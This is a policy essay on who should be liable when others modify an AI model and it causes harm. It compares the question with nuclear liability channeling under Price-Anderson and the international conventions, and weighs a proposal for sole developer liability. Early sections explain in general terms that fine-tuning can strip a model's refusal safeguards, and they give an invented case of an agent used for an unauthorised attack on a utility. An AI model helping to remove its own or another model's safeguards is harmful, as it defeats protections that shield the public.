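# Should the original developer be liable when others make an AI model more dangerous?

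## Modified AI models and the basic rules of liability

Companies that train large AI models often let other people change them. A hospital may train a general model further on its own records, a start-up may connect one to a web browser and a payment system, and a hobbyist may remove the training that makes it refuse certain requests. If the changed model then causes damage, a court has to decide who pays: the original developer (the organisation that trained the model and first released it), the modifier who changed it afterwards, or the person who used the result. One proposal would make the original developer liable for the whole loss, much as nuclear law makes a plant's operator liable for a reactor accident. Others would make each party liable for the full loss, divide the loss by fault, or shield original developers from claims over what other people did to their models.

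### How people change a released model

An AI model of this kind consists of a huge array of numbers, called weights. Software converts a request into numbers, multiplies them through the array and converts the result back to text. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the algorithm starts from nearly random values, compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the weights so that the next output is slightly closer, and repeats. After this stage, the model can only predict the next word or piece of a word. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, work through hard problems at length and refuse some requests.

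Modifiers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further after the developer has finished and so changing its weights. In the simplest version, people write examples of the answers they want, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar answers. In more powerful versions, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring program grades them, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer legal questions or to refuse to give advice on building weapons. Because those refusals depend on the weights, a modifier can also use fine-tuning to remove them.

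Scaffolding is software added around a model without changing its weights. It can include standing instructions, a memory, a search engine, a computer terminal, and sometimes several copies of the model working together. Without scaffolding, a model asked about a computer network can only reply with text. Scaffolding takes a command from that text, runs it on a real machine, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next command, which turns a chatbot into an agent that can act. Ramakrishnan mentions one such system that plans and carries out the synthesis of chemical compounds from fairly open-ended instructions in ordinary language.

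Most modification of AI models is useful. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that original developers rarely have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt a model to every trade, so the benefits reach society largely through modifiers, who range from individuals to large corporations. But they also distinguish two ways a modifier can make a model more dangerous.

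A modification can make a model more dangerous in two ways. It can add capability, so that the model can do something harmful that it could not do before, or can do it better. It can also remove safeguards, so that the model uses a harmful ability it already had but was trained to withhold. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to advise on acquiring chemical weapons until a modifier overrides that training. Neither change requires bad intent. A firm that makes a model better at finding flaws in the firm's own software also makes it better at finding flaws in other software, even if the firm doesn't mean to.

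Whether a modifier removed safeguards or added capabilities matters a lot for liability. If the modifier only removed safeguards, the original developer created the dangerous ability, and the complaint against the developer is that its safeguards were too weak. If the modifier added a capability, that capability is partly or wholly the modifier's work. Many real modifications do both.

### Hosted and open-weight models

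How much an original developer can do about dangerous modifications depends on how it released the model. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. Customers can often fine-tune the model, but the altered copy stays on the same servers. The developer can therefore look for suspicious requests, ask customers to prove who they are, watch for attempts to train the safeguards away, and cut off a customer and any altered copies they have made. Ramakrishnan calls these protections imperfect but substantial. They depend on monitoring, which some organisations lack the capacity to do.

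With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights online and anyone can download, run and alter them. A modifier with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards on a private machine, where the developer will not see it happen. The developer also cannot recall the model. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a better version, but the old copies keep working. A developer can also choose an arrangement between open release and hosted access, such as giving trusted researchers the weights and everyone else an interface. Open release has benefits that hosted access cannot easily match, such as letting outside scientists study a model's internal workings.

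The developer of a hosted model keeps deciding, after release, who gets access, what to watch for, and when to cut someone off, and a court can ask whether it made each of those decisions carefully. A lawsuit over an open-weight model depends almost entirely on what the developer did before it uploaded the file.

### An invented case

The hypothetical case below shows the problem at its most severe, because the original developer is rich, the modifier is poor, and the loss is far more than the modifier can pay.

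- Developer D has 50 billion dollars in assets. It trains a model using more than 10^26 operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training, which puts the model among the largest) and releases it with open weights.
- Modifier M is a start-up with 20 million dollars. It fine-tunes and scaffolds D's model into an agent for authorised security tests, in which the owner of a computer system pays someone to break in and report the weak points.
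- Customer U turns M's agent on a power utility that has authorised nothing. The attack causes 2 billion dollars of property damage.

An agent for security testing has to be good at breaking into systems and willing to try, so M has plausibly increased the danger in both ways, though for a respectable purpose. D did not build the agent and has never heard of U. Who should pay the utility?

Reporters now ask lawyers a similar question. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), Axios asked who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. The candidates it listed included the model maker, the cloud provider, the customising company and the user.

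### Fault and strict liability

The utility has no contract with D, so its claim against D would be a tort claim. Tort law covers lawsuits over harm that one party has caused another. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case.

The general rule in tort law is negligence, which means that a party pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Physical damage to property qualifies, so the invented case includes some. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses such as missed revenue.

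Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough. The second requirement typically limits the defendant's responsibility to injuries it could reasonably have anticipated. U's crime makes causation harder for the utility to prove. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, report that courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They expect many courts to find at least some misuse of AI foreseeable, since AI companies themselves warn of it. They also note that courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, so the outcome could differ from state to state.

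Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Both are strictly liable because judges class such activities as abnormally dangerous. A different form of strict liability covers commercial sellers of defective products, but American law has not settled whether software counts as a product.

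If D tested its model thoroughly, built in sensible safeguards and had good reasons to release the weights, it owes nothing under negligence but 2 billion dollars under strict liability. Under current American law, courts are more likely to apply negligence. Ramakrishnan considers it the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts usually decline to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object has left its control, which is especially relevant to open weights. Holding D strictly liable would probably require new legislation.

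### Several defendants and one loss

Suppose the utility wins against both D and M. The court attributes 25 percent of the fault to D and 75 percent to M, and nobody can find U. (These shares are as invented as the rest, and only show how the arithmetic runs.)

Courts can divide liability in two basic ways. Under several-only liability, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* defines it, each defendant is liable only for its own share of the harm. D pays 500 million dollars. M owes 1.5 billion, pays the 20 million it has and goes out of business, and the utility bears the remaining 1.48 billion. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the entire harm, although the victim can never collect more than the total. The utility demands the full 2 billion from D. Once D pays, it has a claim for contribution, which LSD.Law's dictionary entry *joint and several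 liability* describes as the right of a party that has paid in full to seek repayment from the others responsible. D can claim 1.5 billion dollars from M but can recover at most 20 million.

So when M cannot pay its full share, the rule on shares decides whether the victim or the other defendant bears the loss. The rule varies among American states. A chart by the law firm White and Williams, revised in January 2020, lists joint and several liability as the rule in Delaware and proportionate shares as the general rule for negligence in Connecticut. But when a plaintiff cannot collect a defendant's share, Connecticut courts reallocate it among the remaining defendants. Since D is the only solvent defendant, it must cover the unpaid 1.48 billion dollars in either state, and pays 1.98 billion in total.

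A legislature can also set a liability cap, a ceiling on the damages a party must pay. If a cap limited D's liability to $500 million and M could pay nothing more, the utility would bear the rest of its loss unless a public fund or some other payer covered it.

### The judgment-proof party

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court awards, or if nobody can reach it to collect. M is judgment-proof for 99 percent of this loss. The utility's shortfall is the obvious result, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, was more concerned with what happens before the accident. A party with 30,000 dollars, in his example, treats a liability of 100,000 exactly as it would treat one of 30,000, because it can lose no more than it has. It therefore takes too little care and takes on too many risky activities. (One of his illustrations is a utility with a hundred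 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.)

In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A strictly liable party whose assets y are smaller than L instead minimises something close to x + p(x)y. M's assets are a hundredth of the loss.

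Suppose M could check, before each job, that the owner of the target system has agreed to the test. The check costs 500,000 dollars and cuts the chance of a 2-billion-dollar disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent. This lowers the expected damage from 60 million dollars to 40 million, so the check is clearly worth buying. But M will not buy it under strict liability, because M can lose only its 20 million dollars. Without the check, M expects to lose 3 percent of that, or 600,000 dollars. With it, M spends 500,000 dollars and still expects to lose 400,000, for a total of 900,000.

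Under negligence, however, M does better by running the check, provided that courts count it as reasonable care. M spends 500,000 dollars and owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway, whereas skipping the check means an expected loss of 600,000 dollars. Shavell proves more generally that negligence leads some parties to take care when they have too little money for strict liability to do so. But if M had 10 million dollars instead of 20 million, it would skip the check under either rule. And when M does take care, the utility collects nothing from M.

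Insurance alone does not fix this. If M bought cover for the full 2 billion dollars, 99 percent of the premium would go towards losses that M would never have borne, so M has little reason to buy it unless required to. D could pay the full 2 billion dollars, which is 4 percent of its assets, so the threat of liability gives it reason to guard against the whole loss. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that damages larger than everything a company owns give it no further reason to be careful, which limits the effect of liability even on D.

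### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study accident law usually suggest placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If that party faces the whole loss, it will take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, without being told which ones those are.

This does not at first seem to settle much in the case of D, M and U. U could have prevented everything at no cost by leaving the utility alone, but U acted on purpose and has disappeared. M could have checked its customers' authorisations or built the agent to run only against systems on an approved list. D could have tested for hacking ability before release, tried to make the safeguards harder to remove, or kept the model hosted. The utility could have secured its network better. Some of these precautions would also burden outsiders. If D withholds the weights, every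 legitimate user of the open model loses something, and a proper comparison has to include that loss.

Williams and colleagues warn that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to spot the risks its own changes create, while the original developer is unlikely to predict every change others will make. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though she would also hold the companies that host and deploy models partly responsible when their choices contribute to the harm.

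The party best placed to prevent harm can also be unable to pay for it. If the check that would cost M half a million dollars is the cheapest precaution, then M is the least-cost avoider but can cover only one percent of the damage. D can cover all of it, but gave up control of its model when it published the weights.

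## How nuclear law places liability on the plant operator

American nuclear law ran into a version of this problem in the 1950s. The companies that would run the new reactors controlled them from day to day, but the manufacturers that supplied the equipment were often richer, and a bad accident could cost more than either could pay. Congress chose the operator, meaning the company with the licence to run the plant, and made it arrange money for victims in advance. Many other countries also chose the operator. Lawyers call this channeling: a rule that directs liability for a harm, or the cost of it, to one party chosen beforehand. (The proposal to make an AI model's original developer solely liable takes nuclear channeling as its precedent.)

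### Why suppliers and insurers wanted a special law

Until 1954 the American government and military ran every nuclear facility in the country, so the government was liable for any accident. Congress then let private companies own and operate reactors. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context*, the tort rules of the time could make suppliers, designers, contractors and manufacturers liable as well as operators. A company that had sold one component could face claims from everyone living downwind of the plant.

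Ordinary insurance could not cover that risk. A car insurer can predict next year's claims fairly well because it covers many similar drivers and has long records of their crashes. Reactors were few and had almost no accident record, and a single accident could produce enormous claims. Insurers formed a pool, in which each took a small part of the risk at every plant, but together they could offer only $60 million of cover.

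A draft report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives much of this history. The commission's chairman, Hanson (2021), approved the draft with his edits in *SECY-21-0072*. According to the draft, both power companies and equipment suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability. A General Electric representative was among those who told Congress this in 1957.

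Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Operators had to buy the 60 million dollars of insurance, and the government promised to pay the next 500 million. The act limited liability for any one accident to the total of 560 million dollars, or about 5 billion in 2019 dollars. These protections also covered suppliers.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. It required operators to contribute up to 5 million dollars for each large reactor after a serious accident at any of them. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the contributions could reach 400 million dollars, and the insurance pool offered another 160 million. Together these equaled the original 560 million, and the government's promise to large reactors lapsed. For reactors under 100 megawatts, the government would still pay for damage above the operator's insurance until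 the total reached 560 million dollars.

### How the act pays for an accident today

The operator's own insurance pays first. The act requires a large plant to carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. That is now 500 million dollars per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies, for an average of about 1.5 million dollars a year per site. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near the plant cannot claim for one on its home insurance.

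If the damage exceeds 500 million dollars, every operator of a large reactor pays a share of the excess, even those not involved in the accident. Insurers call this payment a retrospective premium because operators pay it after the loss. The maximum is about 158 million dollars per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the most they could owe together is 15 billion dollars, which operators have promised to pay but have not put into a fund.

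Reactor operators would also have years to pay the premiums they owed after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the maximum yearly payment as $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. Congress set the yearly limit to protect the operators' finances, but the limit could delay payments to victims. If the premiums came in too slowly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could ask Congress for money or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. It could then repay the advance from later premiums.

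A court that expects the claims to exceed these sums can trigger a 5 percent surcharge on the premiums. This brings the maximum to 165.9 million dollars per reactor and the total available to about 16.3 billion. That total is also the cap on the combined liability of everyone the act protects. Congress has committed to consider further compensation if the damage exceeds the cap, and the President would have to send it at least one plan for paying the remaining claims. The act does not specify where the money would come from, though Congress could tax the operators.

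The following table applies these limits to three invented accidents, leaving out legal costs.

| Public damage | The plant's own insurance pays | Operators pay, per reactor | Left for Congress or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | about $13.7 billion |

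Congress must renew the scheme periodically for new reactors to join, but existing reactors stay covered for as long as they run. In 2021 Hanson approved a draft that recommended a ten-year extension, so that Congress could look again at the effects of plant closures and new reactor designs. Congress instead extended the scheme by forty years, to the end of 2065, in a 2024 spending law.

### What a victim has to prove, and where

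The act did not at first change the rules of proof. Many states still required victims to show that somebody had been careless, which could be very hard after a reactor accident. In 1966 Congress added a rule for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a severe release of radioactive material that meets criteria set by the NRC. Once the NRC finds that one has occurred, the operator and everyone else covered lose most of their usual defences. Victims then have to prove only their injury or property damage, the amount of their loss, and that the radioactive material caused it. Brown (2021), in comments for a group of energy contractors, describes the result as a type of no-fault coverage.

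The waiver also covers time limits. Radiation can cause illnesses that appear decades later, when an ordinary claim might be too late. Under the act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a victim of an extraordinary occurrence can sue within three years of when they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the injury and its cause. The operator keeps a few defences, such as arguing that the claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit the loss or deliberately caused the accident.

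For any nuclear accident, extraordinary or not, the federal court in the district where it happened can hear all the claims. If someone sues in a state court, the defendant or the NRC can have the case moved to that federal court. The chief judge can appoint a panel to group similar claims and decide which kinds to hear first. If the damage may exceed the cap, the insurers and operators cannot pay more than 15 percent of the available money without the court's approval. Without this limit, the first people to sue might use up the money before others knew they were ill. For the same reason, the final plan for dividing the money must consider injuries not yet discovered.

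### Three Mile Island

The largest test of the system so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance staff were ready to pay claims by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and people sent back several thousand dollars. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a residents' class action over economic losses. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

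The total for Three Mile Island came to about 71 million dollars, with 42 million in compensation and 29 million in expenses. This was well within the insurance then available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives that figure as 140 million dollars in its backgrounder and 160 million in the 2021 draft. Operators of other reactors did not have to contribute, and they never have had to, because no accident since 1957 has caused public damage above the plant's own insurance. The commission also decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences did not apply.

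Three Mile Island is therefore decent evidence that the insurance pool can pay modest claims quickly, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a catastrophe. According to the 2021 draft, the reactor's radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Nobody knows whether all operators would keep up their payments for six years after an accident that might also have forced some of their own plants to close.

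The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than 90 billion dollars in damage to the public, and the NRC's draft gives more than 200 billion for the accident's damages overall. Three reactors released radioactive material. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at 47.8 billion dollars, since each reactor would trigger its own round of premiums. Even the lower estimate for Fukushima is almost twice that cap.

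### Economic and legal channeling

Suppose a valve fails, radioactive steam escapes, and an investigation finds that the valve's manufacturer was careless. In the United States, the plant's neighbours can still sue the manufacturer, and a court can find it liable. But the operator's insurance and the other operators' premiums cover anyone who may be legally responsible for the accident, whatever their connection with the plant. Under this "omnibus" coverage, as the industry calls it, the manufacturer can lose the case without paying the damages, and the neighbours can bring their claim to the operator instead. At Three Mile Island, this coverage protected the companies that had designed, equipped and maintained the plant as well as its owners.

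This arrangement is economic channeling, in which others can still be held liable but the chosen party's insurance and indemnity pay. Under legal channeling, only the chosen party can be held liable, so a court would reject the neighbours' claim against the valve manufacturer even if everyone agreed that its carelessness had caused the accident.

The idea of legal channeling came largely from a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. American manufacturers wanted to sell reactors in Western Europe, where the Price-Anderson Act would not protect them. The Harvard report argued that suppliers lose control of their equipment when they deliver it, so liability should pass to the operator on delivery. It predicted that victims would otherwise sue suppliers because they had more money. It also argued that having a single defendant would make it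 easier to recover compensation, especially when an accident in one country did damage in another. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, no other industry had excluded its suppliers from liability in this way.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 turned the idea into law. Both make the operator strictly liable and bar victims from claiming against anyone else. They also restrict recourse, the operator's right to recover what it has paid from another party. The operator has recourse only against an individual who meant to cause the damage or a supplier that expressly accepted the risk in its contract. If the valve manufacturer was merely careless and had not expressly accepted the risk, the operator cannot recover anything from it. National laws can take the same approach. Canada's *Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act*, for example, makes the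 operator's liability absolute and includes a section headed "No recourse".

The choice between the two forms of channeling matters less to victims than it might seem. American victims, unlike French ones, can sue the rich manufacturer as well as the operator, but one cap covers both, so suing both does not increase the total available. The main advantage of legal channeling is that suppliers don't have to defend themselves in court.

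The larger differences are in how much compensation is available and who pays for it. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, found that the American scheme offered substantially more compensation than the treaties did, and raised it from the industry. The treaties relied more on public funds, and their members increased that share after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 2004 the members of the Paris Convention agreed to raise the operator's liability to 700 million euros. The change was still not in force in 2008, partly because operators apparently could not find insurers to cover that much, and it took effect in 2022. A few countries, including Germany, Switzerland and Japan, have set no legal limit on the operator's liability, though Faure and Vanden Borre consider it limited in practice.

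The United States never joined the Paris or Vienna Conventions, but in 2008 it ratified a newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which adds to the compensation from national schemes after a large accident. A special clause let the United States keep economic channeling at home. The American law that implements the treaty departs from the general pattern by making nuclear suppliers, rather than operators, fund the American contribution after an accident abroad. The Department of Energy has to decide how much each supplier owes, and in February 2025 it was still working on the formula.

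### India's experiment with supplier liability

India also channeled liability to the operator, but its 2010 Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act gave operators a much wider right of recourse. According to ThePrint, the act let an operator recover from others in three situations. Two were the usual ones, when a written contract provided for recourse and when someone intended to cause damage. The third was when an accident resulted from a supplier's act, including the supply of defective equipment or materials or substandard services, even if the contract did not mention recourse.

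The obvious argument for allowing recourse was that the Indian public would otherwise have paid much of the cost of a foreign company's mistake. State-controlled companies ran all of India's reactors, and the foreign manufacturers hoping to sell to them probably had far more money.

Foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market, and *SHANTI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, names their exposure to "open ended liability" as a key reason. Russia's state-owned reactor builder, however, kept working at Kudankulam in southern India. The exposure may also have been smaller than "open ended" suggests, at least for recourse. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian group that analyses bills for members of parliament, describes recourse as a right to recover some or all of the compensation the operator had paid. The operator's own liability was capped at 15 billion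 rupees, which was under 200 million dollars at late-2025 exchange rates.

Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, reports that India's President signed a new nuclear law on 20 December 2025. The law replaces both the 2010 act and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, and ends the government's monopoly on nuclear power. It removes the operator's right to recover from a supplier simply because the supplier's equipment was defective or its services were poor. Under the new law, an operator has recourse only under a written contract or where someone intended to cause the damage, as under the international treaties. The government sets the date the law takes effect by official notice, and can choose different dates for different parts.

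The new law also doubles the operator's maximum liability to 30 billion rupees for plants above 3.6 gigawatts and sets lower limits for smaller plants, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). The government covers the difference between the operator's limit and an overall ceiling of 300 million special drawing rights, an international accounting unit, or a little over 400 million dollars. The American cap is about forty times that ceiling.

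The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, points out in *Back in Play* that American companies now have a way into the Indian market. But CSIS also notes that renewable energy with storage is cheaper than new nuclear power in most cases, so the change may not lead to many orders. That makes it harder to know how much India lost because of the 2010 act. Because few foreign suppliers entered the market under that act, India's experience mostly concerns whether suppliers are willing to sell and offers little evidence on whether liability makes them more careful.

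### The economists' objection

Channeling removes the suppliers' financial reason to prevent accidents, and a cap on liability weakens the operator's. Faure and Vanden Borre ask whether everyone who helps create the nuclear risk, including suppliers, bears its full cost to society. They cite Trebilcock and Winter's *The economics of nuclear accident law* (1997) as an example of the literature critical of the treaty system.

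A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee put the objection more bluntly, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. The witness argued that the last thing to do, if the aim is to reduce incompetence and negligence, is to tell several potentially responsible parties beforehand that they will be held blameless and the remaining one that it will pay only up to a fixed amount. Canada's limit at the time, set in 1970, was only 75 million Canadian dollars.

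Another weakness of the American scheme is that it spreads most of the cost of a large accident across the industry. In the 10-billion-dollar example above, a company that owns only the failed reactor pays 100 million dollars in retrospective premiums, or one percent of the damage, and a careful company that owns one reactor on the other side of the country pays the same amount. The economist Anthony Heyes, in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the act has substantially relieved individual operators of liability for damage outside their plants.

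The cap is also a subsidy, on this view, since nobody in the industry pays for insurance against losses above it. The NRC's draft collected plant operators' estimates of the costs outside the plant from the most extreme accidents they had modelled, which ranged from about 6 billion to 56.8 billion dollars. With today's cap of 16.3 billion, the worst of these accidents would leave more than 40 billion for taxpayers or victims to cover. The subsidy's value depends on how likely such an accident is, and if the chance is very small, the subsidy might be worth little per year. But that would raise the question of why the industry still considers the cap essential for building new reactors.

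Even without the cap, a utility could not pay for all the damage from a large enough accident. Price-Anderson partly solves this problem by making the owners of dozens of other reactors contribute. Raising their contributions would help more, but only up to a point. In its draft, the NRC found that the companies it examined could afford maximum yearly payments of $20 million to $50 million, but that above $50 million some smaller companies and owners of several reactors might be unable to pay. Supporters of the act also argue that victims might wait longer for compensation, or never receive it, under the normal tort process.

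### What else makes the industry careful

Defenders of channeling argue that operators and suppliers have other reasons to prevent accidents. The Harvard report argued that an operator facing all the liability would choose only suppliers with the best safety reputations, so a careless manufacturer would lose its customers. This depends on the operator being able to tell good equipment from bad before an accident and having enough at stake. Liability caps and shared premiums reduce that stake.

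However, an accident can also cost operators a lot in damage to their own plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took around 12 years and cost about 973 million dollars, almost fourteen times as much as the claims from outside the plant. An operator who wants to avoid losing a reactor will try to prevent a meltdown, and will want reliable valves, whether or not it would have to compensate the neighbours. Insurance weakens this incentive a little, because the NRC has since required operators to carry at least 1.06 billion dollars of cover for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant.

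The insurance pool could lose up to 500 million dollars at any site, which gives it good reason to inspect plants and to charge more where it finds problems. The retrospective premium gives operators a similar interest in each other's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe more than 1.6 billion dollars because of a mistake at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they evaluate each other's plants. Liability was probably only part of the reason, since another bad accident anywhere could also have led to tighter rules for every reactor or turned the public against nuclear power.

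None of this gives operators much reason to pay for precautions that protect only the neighbours. A company may gain a lot from a better cooling system, which could save its reactor, but much less from a filter that would reduce the radiation released after the reactor is lost. Licensing therefore has to secure those precautions. An operator needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, and the commission can require safety measures, as it did after Fukushima, without waiting for someone to be injured and sue.

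Congress relied on regulation even more heavily for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The government can cover their entire liability to the public, currently up to $16.6 billion per accident, so the threat of damages gives them almost no reason to be careful. The department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against directors and employees who knowingly and wilfully break those rules.

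## The case for making the original developer solely liable

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed applying the nuclear approach to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for AI catastrophes and would have to carry insurance. Trout was an independent researcher when he wrote this. He now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a professional interest in the compulsory insurance he recommends.

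The special rule would apply only to what Trout calls a Critical AI Occurrence, an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute would need a more precise definition, and he suggests several tests: damage above a set amount, particular technical failures, threats such as biological or nuclear weapons, and harm to critical infrastructure. If an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, the ordinary rules would still apply.

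The developer would be strictly liable for a Critical AI Occurrence but would keep a few defences, such as that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the loss. As under legal channeling, only the developer would be liable, and its total liability would be capped.

### Why there should be one defendant

Without an exclusive rule, the utility in the invented case would probably sue both D and M, and perhaps the company whose servers ran the agent. Each would hire experts to argue that somebody else's work caused the attack. Each would also want insurance against paying the full $2 billion, so insurers might have to provide $6 billion of cover for a $2 billion loss. If only D can be liable, one $2 billion policy is enough. This is roughly why Trout expects exclusive liability to reduce litigation, lower premiums and let insurers commit more money to the industry.

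Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds an argument for strict liability. A liability insurer can reduce its payouts by making accidents rarer or by making carelessness harder to prove, and he thinks cyber insurers have sometimes preferred the second. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the insurer gains nothing by hiding it. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, since courts tend to judge a company's care against what its competitors do.

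### Why it should be the developer

Here Trout relies on the idea of the least-cost avoider. He cites economic studies that found developers can usually prevent AI harms more cheaply than the businesses that operate the systems. An operator can do less to prevent harm when the model acts more independently, or when the developer knows much more about the model than the operator does. Both are likely with the most advanced agents. For example, a hospital that rents one can't retrain it and may not know why it fails.

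However, someone who modifies a model is in a different position from someone who only uses it. A modifier that strips out the safeguards knows what it has removed, and probably knows more about the altered model than D does. M could also have easily checked its customers' authorisations, whereas D could do almost nothing after release. The studies are therefore better evidence for making D liable for flaws in its own model than for M's changes. In his 2025 paper, Trout leaves it to others to decide who the least-cost avoider is, though he sees a growing consensus, with a range of caveats, that it is the developer.

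Another argument is that competition tends to favor developers that underestimate the danger of their models. Trout, following van der Merwe and colleagues, expects AI companies to face something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction and regret it. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, and three developers estimate it at 0.2, 1 and 1.8 percent. They are right on average, but the most optimistic company will spend the least on safety and release its models soonest, and it may then win most of the market.

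The threat of a lawsuit won't fully correct this, because a company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely will think a lawsuit is too. An insurance premium is harder to ignore, because the company has to pay it every year and its size depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurers can also fall prey to the winner's curse, since the cheapest insurer may be the one that most underestimates the risk, but Trout points out that insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty.

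### Insurers as inspectors

Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer by inspecting them. With no record of AI catastrophes, an insurer would have to work out how one might happen and then examine the developer to see how likely it is. In most markets, an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, which discourages it from paying. But the potential losses from AI are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power, and a single pool would keep the benefits of its own research.

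An alternative to a pool is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American nuclear operators have one, and it requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, their peer-review body. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings and the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

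Some evidence from other industries suggests that insurance can make large accidents less likely. Trout reviewed studies of environmental insurance and found that cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to reduce harm overall. But cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase harm, because insured companies take less care.

But AI developers may be harder to assess than storage tanks. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, argue that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout accepts that this is difficult, but replies that premiums based on crude facts, such as a company's size and the industries it sells to, would at least discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity. The blogger aashishreddy adds that nuclear insurers could study fairly stable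 reactor designs and trace a clear path from a failed reactor to an injury, while AI systems change quickly and their failures are poorly understood.

Modification makes the insurer's job harder still. D's insurer can examine D's tests and safeguards before release, but M is not its customer, and D can't tell it what strangers will do with the weights. The insurer might do better with a hosted model, because it could require D to check customers' identities and share usage data. Even so, U's attack was a crime, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) accept in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse.

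### Whether a cap weakens the developer's care

A cap on liability seems to invite carelessness, since the original developer would not pay for damage above it. Trout replies that even without a cap, a company can't lose more than it has, so a cap above that amount doesn't reduce what it has at stake.

Suppose D, with its $50 billion, could spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $40 billion disaster from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The precaution lowers the expected damages by $40 million, so D should take it if there is no cap on liability or if the cap is $60 billion. But with a cap of $20 billion, the precaution saves D only $20 million in expected damages, which is less than it costs, so D would do better to skip it.

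Combining a high cap with compulsory insurance could make D more careful than unlimited liability without insurance would. If a disaster could cost $200 billion, an uninsured D treats it as a $50 billion loss. If D had to insure up to a cap of $100 billion, and its premium fell as it became safer, it would have reason to act as if it could lose $100 billion. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful. He expects it would only lead them to build and release less.

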